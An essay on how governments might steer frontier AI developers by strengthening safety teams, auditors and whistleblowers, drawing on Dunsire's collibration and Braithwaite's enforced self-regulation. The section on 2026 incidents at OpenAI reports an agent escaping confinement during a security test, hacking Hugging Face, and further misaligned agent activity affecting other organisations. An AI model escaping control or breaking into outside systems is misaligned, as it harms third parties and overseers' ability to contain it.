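# Steering frontier AI developers by strengthening some actors against others

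## Frontier AI developers and the groups that try to influence them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of a small group that also includes Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities may help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A model may also pursue aims that its developer never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Governments therefore want some influence over how these companies work.

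Governments can regulate AI developers directly by setting the required conduct, checking it and punishing breaches. Under a licensing system, for example, no company may release a model without an agency's permission. Governments can also leave the conduct unspecified and strengthen people who already press for caution, such as a company's safety staff, auditors or insurers, an approach political scientists call collibration. Whether collibration can work on AI companies depends a good deal on who those people are, what they know and how hard others push against caution.

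### The decisions at stake

The public sees when a company releases a model, but outsiders seldom see its earlier decisions about which dangers to test for, how much computing power and staff time to give safety work, and how its own staff may use the model before release.

Most large developers have published part of this in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the developer tests for and sets out what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework. Nine of them set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level makes known routes to severe harm significantly worse, and OpenAI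 promises not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development too, whether or not it plans a release.

The company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, which leaves room for dispute. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes from early 2026. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High for cybersecurity, without clearly meeting its framework's standard for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Google released a Gemini model that more than doubled its predecessor's score on a reasoning test, and at first pointed to safety evaluations of the older model. It later said it had run additional ones.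 Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such changes, and the companies would describe these disputes differently. But it is hard to dispute her underlying point that no independent body settles such disagreements before a model is released.

Developers publish little about how they divide computing power between safety work and other uses, but there is a trade-off, because a chip that runs a safety test could be serving a paying customer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones.

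A company's internal use of its own AI systems is what outsiders can see least. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, and a company that automates some of it can pull further ahead of its rivals. The company may then have reason not to sell its best model at all. A law that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would not cover a model kept for internal use.

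### Who presses for speed

Investors have enormous sums that depend on the growth of AI developers. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale. The first $81.3 billion was already a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has postponed his company's listing until it can "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating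 ambition* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus discloses spending commitments of about $895.4 billion, far more than the company raised, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, the company would need about thirteen years to take in enough revenue to cover its commitments. It has therefore planned on further growth, and a long pause would jeopardize that plan.

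Shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to move faster. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the stock held by its business partners generally carries no vote. Investors' influence comes from being able to sell their shares or refuse to provide more money. They learn about the company largely from its own filings. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document contains little about risks to everyone else.

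Customers know how well a model does their work but very little about how its developer tested it. They can switch to a rival, which pushes developers to cut prices. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with the competition in practical use. Product teams inside each developer feel the pressure from customers first. They know what customers want and what rivals have just released, they argue for launch dates, and a delay costs them sales.

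Rivals can put pressure on a developer without lobbying, just by continuing to release models. Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls. His reasons deserve some care because he was explaining his own company's decision, but few people were better placed to see that pressure.

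Even a chief executive who wants to slow down may feel unable to do it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus filed the next month as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest must wait until the whole industry acts.

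Parts of government also push for speed. They stand to lose economic growth and a lead over China if development slows, and they can block other regulators. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal safety requirements to replace them. Governments are also customers, and the US military had blacklisted Anthropic before the company filed to go public, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. State legislatures have been more willing to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

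### Who presses for caution

| Group | What it knows | What it can do | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams (staff whose job is to find and reduce the risks of the company's models) | Test results, near misses, how colleagues use unreleased models | Advise, object, and delay a launch where management allows it | Influence, jobs, shares in the company |
| Some board members | Mostly what managers tell them | Question managers, replace the chief executive | Their seats and reputations |
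| Whistleblowers | Particular facts that the company keeps private | Go to a regulator, a court or the press | Careers, and sometimes the cost of a lawsuit |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | Publish findings, decline to vouch for a claim | Access and future work |
| Insurers | Past losses and the answers to their own questions | Raise the price of cover, attach conditions, refuse | Money, if they misjudge the risk |
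| Litigants | Their own injury, and later the documents that a court makes the company hand over | Seek damages or a court order | Legal costs and years of waiting |
| Civil society groups | Published documents and leaks | Campaign, lobby, compare promises with conduct | Funding and credibility |

Of the groups that try to influence frontier AI developers, safety teams know the most, but they work for the people they would have to stop. Courts can compel a company to act, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred and on the basis of documents that someone had to know to request.

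Formal powers that favour caution also turn out to be weaker than they look. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board. These are stronger safeguards than most companies have, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, without a particular focus on AI safety.

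Outside evaluators depend on developers to give them access. Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of them lasting access, much like an employee's, to check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun. Until a law requires such access, a company that grants it can presumably withdraw it.

Groups that favor caution also disagree about how much they want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a civil society group, calls Amodei's later proposals a step in the right direction but asks for much more: a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a determined attempt at an international deal. An insurer worried about next year's claims has no reason to ask for either. A government's choice of which group to strengthen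 therefore also determines what kind of caution it will get.

### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped confinement during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. It attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, a situation Stix and colleagues had warned about a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has investigated from outside, and California has sued.

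By 26 September OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October it disclosed four further incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

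Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. But he warned in September that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. This forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI, although Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too.

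According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone inside the company knew of the risk in time but lacked the power to make executives act on it. Giving such a person more influence is the kind of change collibration aims for.

### Why a government might prefer to steer indirectly

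Officials know much less than developers do. Stix and colleagues cite an international expert report for the claim that very little is publicly known about internal deployment, and they found the gap wide enough to be a governance problem in itself. An agency has to close that gap before it can write detailed rules, whereas strengthening a safety team lets it use what the team already knows. But as the October disclosures show, the developer itself can take months to discover an incident, and until then its staff may have nothing to pass on.

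The technology also changes faster than rules do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems, and that researchers have no stable consensus to replace them. Even the companies' own documents go out of date quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analysed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework in December 2025, and by February Anthropic had published version 3.0.

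Public agencies are also short of expertise. They want to hire many of the same specialists as the developers, but Anthropic alone had $146.6 billion in cash and other available funds at the end of September, so agencies probably don't often win that competition.

Gallagher explains that lawmakers in California and New York built on the companies' frameworks partly because nothing else would have passed. She accepts that officials should probably not write the technical standards, but objects that the companies now both write them and judge whether they have met them. The penalties are also light. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for each violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in its third quarter.

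At the federal level, the White House has settled for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Evaluators and boards are both among the groups that press for caution, but because the accord is voluntary, a company could take back any power it gives them.

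Amodei has since argued for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast companies may advance, including a limit on letting AI systems build their own successors. Some of this would strengthen outsiders against management. But the speed limits are direct regulation, and officials would have to measure progress inside a company and decide how much is too much, a judgement few agencies are now equipped to make.

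## How a government can steer by shifting a contest between others

A government that wants smaller pay rises can fix wages by law, or it can leave wages to bargaining and make strikes harder to call. Governments often take the second approach, changing the terms of a contest between others. The political scientist Dunsire could find no general name for this practice, so in *Manipulating Social Tensions* (1993) he called it collibration.

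The term "co-librate" comes from weighing. When the weights in one pan of a letter balance nearly match the letter in the other, the scales librate, or swing gently around the horizontal. To co-librate is to join in, as a dishonest butcher does by putting a thumb on the pan. In a shorter restatement, *Rigging the arena* (Dunsire, 1994) uses the example of a child standing at the middle of a seesaw, who can lift an adult at either end by leaning a little.

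Dunsire's definition of collibration starts from groups that are already in lasting opposition. The government uses the energy of their conflict to reach its own aim "by altering the conditions of engagement without destroying the tension", unless it wants to destroy the tension. It may strengthen one side or hold another back, and helping one side need not harm the other. *Tipping the balance* (Dunsire 2007) gives handicaps in sport and cooling-off periods as examples. A cooling-off period weakens a pushy seller by letting the customer cancel a purchase. Below, the word covers any AI policy that fits the definition, whatever its supporters call it.

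Some interventions replace the contest with the government's own decision instead of shifting it. The Belgian government did this when it decided that the economy could no longer sustain free wage bargaining and froze wages. Sweden and Britain each passed a long series of labour laws that favoured one side, workers in Sweden and employers in Britain, but both governments still expected the two sides to settle wages between themselves.

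Dunsire traces the idea to Spinoza, who in 1677 proposed leaving army officers unpaid, so that they would want war for the spoils, and paying senators from duties on trade, so that they would want peace. Neither group would need much supervision, because each would watch the other.

### Rules, weights and forums

Dunsire distinguishes three forms of collibration, which he calls canalizing, biasing and formalizing. A government can use money, law, information or its own staff for any of them.

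Canalizing changes the rules of the contest. British Conservative governments, for example, took a tactic away from unions by outlawing secondary picketing, in which strikers picket the company's headquarters or another of its plants.

Biasing means helping or hindering one side of a contest without changing its rules. The same governments offered to pay for postal ballots in union elections to weaken the activists who dominated open meetings. The most common examples are selective taxes and compulsory disclosure. A lower tax on unleaded petrol makes it cheaper relative to leaded, but drivers can still buy either. Requiring lenders to publish interest charges in a standard form gives borrowers information that lenders already had.

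Dunsire contrasts disclosure with an ordinary safety standard, which takes the risky product off the market. Disclosure instead lets buyers decide whether the product is worth the risk. That works when the buyer bears the risk. A company that pays for access to an AI model is seldom the victim when somebody else uses the model in a cyberattack, so disclosure to customers alone would do little to reduce the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Regulators, litigants or campaigners would have to act on the information.

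Formalizing creates a forum for groups that have had no reason to talk. In 1989 some officials in the German economics ministry wanted to set up a forum, perhaps to be called the Solar Forum, to give the small, scattered makers of solar and wind equipment a counterweight to the nuclear industry's Atomic Forum. Colleagues on the nuclear side of the ministry objected, and the electricity suppliers would join only if all the usual energy interests did too, so it became a broader Forum for Energies of the Future. The nuclear industry thought it superfluous but felt obliged to attend, and so had to hear criticism from much smaller firms. Dunsire considers this the weakest form of collibration. It obliges strong groups to argue their case in front of other groups, but they may still get their way.

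### The Swedish safety delegates

Swedish safety law applied the method inside the workplace. It gave elected safety delegates the power to stop a machine they considered dangerous, but the stop was temporary until an official inspector confirmed it.

Suppose the guard on a press has worked loose. Without the law, a worker can tell the foreman, who may order a repair or say the job has to go out first. The press keeps running while they argue, so delay suits the employer. A worker who refuses to use the press risks trouble.

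Under the law, the delegate can switch the press off, and it stays off while the two sides argue. Each idle hour costs the employer money, so an employer who agrees with the delegate has a reason to fix the guard at once, and one who disagrees has a reason to get the inspector there quickly. If the inspector finds the press safe, it starts again. Much of the law's effect may come without any stoppage, because a foreman who knows the delegate can stop the press will probably listen sooner.

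The state relies on someone who works near the machine and can see the problem, and its own inspector makes the final decision, so it does not need a detailed rule about guards for every kind of press. Dunsire describes the law as "privileging whistle-blowers". In his view, it changed the balance of power in the plant but not the source of that power; the employer still owned the machines and ran the plant.

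A delegate could also stop a machine to pressure the employer in an unrelated dispute, and Dunsire notes that safety stewards did learn to use their powers for partisan advantage. The inspector is the safeguard against this, so inspectors must arrive soon and be able to tell a dangerous machine from a safe one. They can judge a loose machine guard more easily than an AI model. If an inspector took six weeks to judge whether a model was safe to release, whoever could order a "temporary" stop would have a great deal of power, and developers would fight hard over who that was.

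Dunsire explains how a small legal change can shift a contest, but he gives no figures on how often delegates stopped work, how often inspectors agreed with them, or whether accidents fell. His account is therefore not evidence of how much safety Sweden gained.

### When the method can work

Collibration needs a conflict that stays within bounds on its own. Dunsire calls such a conflict compensatory, because a gain by one side provokes a push of similar strength from the other. Wage bargaining is usually like this. He calls an arms race or a blood feud reinforcing, because every move makes the conflict worse and nothing pulls it back. A government that strengthens one side of a feud is likely to make the feud worse.

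The groups also have to act, because opinions and interests that nobody pursues have no effect on the contest. In 1992 a British committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury recommended that companies appoint enough outside directors to offset the power of their managers, and that committees of these directors settle the managers' contracts. Over the next year executive pay rose sharply at many companies, often on the recommendation of these committees. Large investors together usually owned a controlling interest and could have objected, but by tradition they left managers alone as long as dividends were satisfactory. A law that put more independent directors on the boards of AI companies could fail in the same way if the new directors had no strong wish to resist managers.

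Dunsire adds that the opposing forces must be roughly equal, so that luck favours each side at different times without moving the balance far. The government's shift must also be small. In a tug-of-war, better boots for two or three people may give their team a slight edge, but an extra man would probably ruin the contest. Similarly, a loan guarantee scheme cannot sustain itself if the government backs people who fall far short of a bank's usual terms, because too little money comes back.

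Finally, the government must understand the contest. British ministers made unions hold a secret ballot before a strike, expecting ordinary members to be less militant than their leaders. The law backfired because unions turned the ballots into campaigns that rallied the members. The need to understand the contest removes some of the method's appeal. Officials who collibrate do not need to know exactly what safe conduct is, but they do need to know what each side wants, how much it cares and how it will respond. Companies may be no more open about their internal politics than about their technology.

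Even where these conditions hold, Dunsire would keep governments away from some conflicts. In Northern Ireland, where one division dominated all the others, any hint that the government favored one side provoked an extreme reaction from the other.

### What a government gains and gives up

This approach appeals to governments mainly because they do not have to specify exactly what they want. They can leave the parties to argue over standards and do most of the monitoring, so governments need fewer inspectors. Dunsire admits that vagueness also suits politicians, because it is hard to show that a minister has missed a goal that was never precise. But without a stated goal, other people cannot easily tell whether the policy has worked.

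Collibration is also imprecise. A government can usually choose the direction of a shift but cannot predict its size, and the effects may spread to other conflicts that involve the same groups. Dunsire advises making a small shift, letting things settle and then deciding whether to make another, which takes time. He would use a different instrument when a government needs a prompt or exact result, and some aims in AI policy require exact results. For example, stronger safety teams might make a company less likely to release a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, but they could not guarantee that it wouldn't.

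German health policy gives an idea of what a long effort can achieve. By the 1970s doctors had more bargaining power than the public health insurance funds that paid them. The funds had different rules and fees, charged premiums ranging from 8% to 15%, and sometimes competed with one another in negotiations, and the doctors exploited these divisions. The government wanted to slow the growth of health costs, so it used a series of laws to bring the funds closer together. The funds did become more united, and the doctors accepted a cap on their total fees, though the government was also threatening to regulate at the time. But overall health costs did not come down, so shifting the balance between doctors and funds was not enough to achieve the government's aim.

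Dunsire still rates collibration as good value for money because, he argues, the parties bear the cost of policing. This is plausible, but he measured neither the costs nor the results. The parties' costs matter too, and they can grow when a government makes a contest closer.

### A worked example

A small model in the style of the economics of contests shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and is not Dunsire's.

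Two sides in an AI company disagree about whether to delay a launch. The cautious side puts in effort s and the commercial side puts in effort c. Effort might mean staff time or evidence, and the model counts it in the same units as the stakes. Caution wins with probability

p = ws / (ws + c)

where w is the tilt. At w = 1, equal efforts give equal chances. At w = 2, each unit of the cautious side's effort counts double, as it might if a law obliged managers to answer safety objections in writing.

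Winning is worth 1 to the cautious side and 4 to the commercial side. Each side chooses the effort that makes its expected gain, minus the effort itself, as large as possible, and treats the other's effort as given. The cautious side therefore maximises p − s, and the commercial side maximises 4(1 − p) − c. Setting the derivative of each expression to zero gives

wc / (ws + c)² = 1  and  4ws / (ws + c)² = 1.

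Both left-hand sides equal 1, so setting them equal gives c = 4s. The commercial side puts in four times as much effort because it has four times as much at stake, and the tilt does not change that ratio. Substituting c = 4s into the equations gives p = w / (w + 4) and s = 4w / (w + 4)². The same steps with other stakes give the last two rows of the table.

| Situation | Tilt (w) | Commercial stake | Caution's effort | Commercial effort | Caution's chance |
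|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 20% |
| Government helps caution | 2 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 33% |
| The launch then becomes more valuable | 2 | 8 | 0.16 | 1.28 | 20% |
| Government lowers the commercial stake instead | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 33% |

Doubling the tilt raises the cautious side's chance of winning from 20% to 33%. Both sides also put about 39% more effort into the argument. Because their efforts grow in proportion, the extra effort uses more of the company's resources without affecting who wins.

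If the launch then becomes twice as valuable to the commercial side, the cautious side's chance of winning falls back to 20%. Doubling the tilt exactly offsets a doubling of the commercial stake. If the commercial stake in a launch grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue, about twelvefold in a year, the tilt would also have to grow twelvefold to keep the cautious side's chance unchanged.

A government could also reduce what the commercial side stands to gain, for example by making the company pay for harm that a hasty launch causes. Halving that stake gives the cautious side the same 33% as the tilt does, but total effort falls from 0.80 to 0.67 instead of rising to 1.11. In this model, weakening the motive for haste wastes less effort than strengthening the people who resist it.

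The model covers only a single decision by two sides that know each other's stakes, while real opponents meet repeatedly and can try to remove the tilt itself, perhaps by lobbying against the law or hiring more obliging safety staff. It treats every delay as a success for caution, although some delays are mistakes. It also reaches an equilibrium however large the tilt, so it cannot represent the collapse that Dunsire expected when a government adds too much weight.

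### Why the effect wears off

Dunsire expected most collibrations to have "a short half-life", partly because circumstances change, as the stakes do in the model. Compulsory strike ballots, for instance, have little effect once union members no longer want to strike.

The people involved also adapt. Food companies look for gaps in the labelling rules, and the rule that taxis must have meters has a gap because it does not cover private hire cars. People become harder to manage once they realise that a government is managing them.

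Dunsire thought routine did the most damage. If a government gives money to a weaker group to even up a contest, but pays every year without checking how the contest is going, the money becomes an ordinary subsidy. A handicap that nobody reviews likewise becomes an ordinary regulation. A government too pleased with its first success can also keep adding handicaps until one side can no longer resist. The state then has to check the winner itself. Dunsire suspected that something like this had happened in British industrial relations.

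Forums can also decay if the rival groups that a government brought together unite against it. Dunsire compares this problem to the one a medieval king had with his barons, and mentions a British dispute over testing fourteen-year-olds in which the education sector stopped fighting internally and opposed the minister instead.

A government that relies on collibration has to keep monitoring the contest and adjusting its support for each side. This requires skilled officials for as long as the policy lasts, so the savings from employing fewer inspectors may be smaller than they first appear.

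### Who answers for the outcome

Dunsire took seriously the worry that quietly shifting the balance of power can sound underhand. He replied that most collibration needs a law, a regulation or public spending, and so goes through the usual checks. A rule that puts workers on company boards applies to every company of the same type. He conceded that forums and informal bargaining leave less of a record, but thought them no worse in this respect than diplomacy.

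It is clearer who approved the intervention than who is responsible for the result. If a law strengthens a company's safety team and the company releases a dangerous model anyway, the managers and the safety team can blame each other, and the government can say it made no decisions about the model.

The legal scholar Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, is more hopeful about such overlaps. He gives the example of a British prison run by a private company. The director answers to a controller, whom the Prison Service places on site, and also to inspectors, an ombudsman, auditors, the courts and the company's own management. These overseers care about different things, and Scott would use the tension between them. If pressure to save money leads to harsh treatment of prisoners, he suggests that changing the financial incentives, or making it easier for prisoners to complain or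 go to court, may be better than the obvious remedy of strengthening the inspectors. Changing the incentives would be like lowering the commercial stake in the contest model.

Overlapping watchdogs also offer some protection against capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve those it watches. A controller who works beside the director every day may start to see things the director's way, but another watchdog would probably notice. The protection fails if the director can hide the same information from all of them. AI companies present a similar risk, since their boards, auditors and insurers may all depend on test results that the companies produced.

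One watchdog can weaken another. When British Telecom challenged the telecoms regulator in court and lost, the regulator's head used the judgment to dismiss criticism from a parliamentary committee. Scott concludes that interventions in such a network have indirect and unpredictable effects, and adds that a powerful firm may come to dominate the network.

The sociologist Jessop, in *Social Imaginaries, Structuration, Learning, and Collibration*, gave "collibration" a broader meaning. He uses it to describe a government rebalancing whole methods of coordination, such as markets, state command and partnership, while its own power to command always remains in the background. Jones (2024), in *Spaces of Collibration*, applies this meaning to regional policy in England, where governments have changed the arrangements for economic development more than fifty times since the early 1970s. Jones argues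 that the state keeps rival aims and bodies in tension to preserve its own influence, even though inequality between regions has persisted. This claim is hard to test because almost any reorganisation would fit it. But it raises the possibility that a government will keep adjusting a contest in order to look active.

Jessop's main objection, which also applies to Dunsire's narrower version, is that collibration is never just a technical repair, because it always affects who holds power over whom. He is particularly suspicious of partnerships, which can absorb the energy and expertise of leading critics and make them share responsibility for decisions they would otherwise have opposed. A critic who joins an AI company's safety council may learn far more about its models but may have to stop criticising them in public.

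## Enforced self-regulation: companies write the rules and the state enforces them

A government that relies on collibration never has to state exactly what a company must do, so a court may have nothing to enforce. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had earlier proposed a method that also strengthens watchdogs inside a company but produces definite rules. Under his proposal, in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), each company writes its own rules and the state then enforces them as law. He was responding to two failures. Government agencies wrote detailed rules slowly and at great expense, and the rules fitted few of the companies they covered. Companies that voluntarily regulated themselves stopped the violations that cost them money, but commonly ignored advice that would reduce their profits.

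### From a company's draft to a punishable offence

Coal mining is a good example because roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents in American mines and the right roof support depends on the mine. Under enforced self-regulation, a mining company writes a roof-support plan for a particular mine. Miners, local residents and campaign groups comment on the draft. A public agency then approves the plan or returns it as too lax. The agency cannot approve a plan that falls below a minimum standard set by the legislature.

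The company must also set up an independent compliance group, whose staff inspect the mine and recommend discipline for anyone who breaks the plan. Government inspectors still make occasional spot checks, but they spend most of their time auditing the group. They check whether it is independent, how hard it searches for violations and how many offenders the company has punished. A company that departs from its plan breaks the law, even though it wrote the plan.

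Parts of this model already existed. American mining companies wrote roof plans for the government to approve, and a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison after a breach of one plan led to a roof fall that killed a miner. But Braithwaite found no industry that used the whole model, so his evidence is about its parts.

He expected specific rules to be easier to enforce than general ones. Most countries required company accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and a company on trial could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its practices. A company that had written its own detailed accounting rules would lose that defence. Rules could also change faster, because the agency could tell every company to write stricter ones at once when a new danger appeared. Willing companies would follow their new rules while the agency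 argued with the rest.

Different companies could also have different rules, and Braithwaite borrows an argument for this from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose breaking a pollution rule costs a company 10 on average, allowing for the chance of escaping detection. A mild rule costs a new plant 4 and an old plant 8 to obey, so both obey it. A rule twice as strict costs the new plant 9 and the old plant 20. The old plant now does better by breaking the rule, so total pollution falls by no more than it did under the mild rule. If the agency instead applies the strict rule to the new plant and the mild rule to the old one, the reduction is 50% larger. These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the penalty. If breaking a rule cost only 3, neither plant would obey even the mild rule.

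The minimum standard is harder to set for AI than for coal. One large coal company had 21 lost-time injuries for every 200,000 hours worked underground, and another had only 3. Five large producers stayed below 6, so legislators could tell the agency to expect the same of every company. An AI regulator has no comparable count of catastrophes, so it would have to judge a developer's methods without knowing how well they work.

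### The duty to report an override

Compliance staff can usually only advise, and managers can ignore them. Braithwaite would require the compliance director to tell the agency whenever management overrode the compliance group's advice. A director who failed to report this would commit a crime. The director might also have to sign a declaration every three months that the company had either corrected each violation the group found or reported it.

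Suppose a manager asks the director to overlook a violation. If the director agrees and the violation comes to light later, the agency can subpoena the group's reports, find the original warning and prosecute the director for hiding it. If the director reports being overruled, the company risks prosecution instead. The manager can see that the director will probably report it, and correcting the violation will often harm the company less than a prosecution would. Braithwaite thought a few prosecutions of directors would probably be enough to make the threat work.

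Braithwaite's example is Kepone, a pesticide that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year. Unlawfully dumping it into the James River eventually cost the company almost $30 million, or fifty years of Kepone profits. Braithwaite had little doubt that the company would have stopped if a compliance group had threatened to report it. This is easier to say with hindsight, since the managers did not know how much the dumping would cost. But the chief executive did not even know what Kepone was until the scandal broke, and a reported override would at least have brought the matter to his attention.

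The agency would not see the group's ordinary reports. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made drug laboratories set up quality units, companies objected that the units would write less frankly if officials and consumer groups could read their findings. The FDA agreed not to ask for the findings. Braithwaite would keep the group's reports secret only while management follows its advice. He admits that this secrecy puts the government in an awkward position, because some of the reports it agrees not to read will describe crimes.

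If OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings before the 2026 incidents, as The New York Times reported, a duty of this kind might have brought those warnings to an agency in time. But it would have applied only if the safety staff had made a formal recommendation. Managers would therefore have a reason to settle disagreements before anyone writes them down, or to appoint a director who seldom objects. The agency would have to catch this when it audits the group. Managers might also give in to demands that went further than the rules intended, as Braithwaite concedes.

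### The evidence for inside inspectors

Braithwaite argued that company inspectors can reach more places and inspect them more thoroughly than government inspectors can. As an example of greater reach, he cited the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body that inspected its members for breaches of federal rules. It inspected 45% of its members in 1968, while government inspectors visited 5.5% of the dealers outside the association in 1969.

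The difference is large, but the two figures come from different years and different groups of dealers, and they cover inspections but not the number of violations found. The association was also separate from the companies it inspected, so its record is weak evidence about whether a group inside one company would stand up to its own managers.

The evidence on thoroughness fits the model more closely. At an American company's drug plant in Australia, a team from headquarters, usually three inspectors, made two unannounced visits a year and stayed for over a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The company therefore spent roughly thirty inspector-days a year at the plant, compared with the government's one.

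Inside inspectors could also use methods that government officials could not. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would treat any weak test result as a mistake and record the drug as full strength, so he secretly put understrength samples into their work to see if they noticed. A medical director who suspected a scientist of running ten trials and inventing another ninety could check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used. Another company told its staff to answer an FDA inspector's questions but volunteer nothing, while its own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

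Braithwaite drew on interviews with over 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, many of whom spoke in confidence. The executives presumably had some wish to look good, and the strong compliance groups he found were at the more reputable drug companies. He also separates a company's ability to regulate itself from its willingness to do so. A drug company has a commercial reason to catch a bad batch, which would hurt its own customers, but an AI developer has less reason to look for dangers that fall mainly on people who never bought its product.

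### The weaknesses Braithwaite concedes

Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about whether a compliance group could be independent of the company that pays it. He accepted that nobody could guarantee this, because managers who cannot dismiss a compliance officer can still refuse travel requests, move staff around or assign bad offices. He proposed letting the compliance group control its own budgets, bonuses and appointments, and having its head report directly to the chief executive or a board committee.

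At some American drug companies, only the president can already overrule the quality director, and only in writing. Losing a batch might be a serious problem for a marketing manager with customers waiting, but it is minor for the president, who would be foolish to risk a scandal over it. This reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because a developer has only a few leading models and its chief executive may want a launch as badly as the product team does.

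Braithwaite had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies will write rules they can evade. Their lawyers will study a draft more closely than any official does, and some loopholes will get through. He replied only that companies also exploit loopholes in government rules, and that he suspected short, specific rules would give them fewer opportunities. He thought researchers would have to settle the question by looking at results.

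Braithwaite was more confident about the agency's workload. Mine safety officials could approve most plans in a couple of working days, although an innovative plan might take thirty. Only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, so even at thirty days each, approving them all would take about 360 working days, less than two people could do in a year. The agency would need more time if companies revised their frameworks often, but its main difficulty would probably be finding people who can tell a good framework from a bad one. Braithwaite expected fairly junior officials to handle routine approvals, but he knew that a careless approval could be fatal. He attributed the crash in Antarctica of an Air New Zealand plane carrying 257 people partly to inadequate scrutiny of an unusual flight route.

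Private negotiations between a company and an agency can also become too friendly. Braithwaite pointed out that local people sometimes care more about one company's rules than national campaigners do. He noted that protests by miners had forced the agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. He would not allow negotiation over other dangers. He wanted one national limit on coal dust, and he thought any mine that could not meet it should close. He would also keep direct inspection for companies too small to support a compliance group.

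### A ladder of sanctions and a third party

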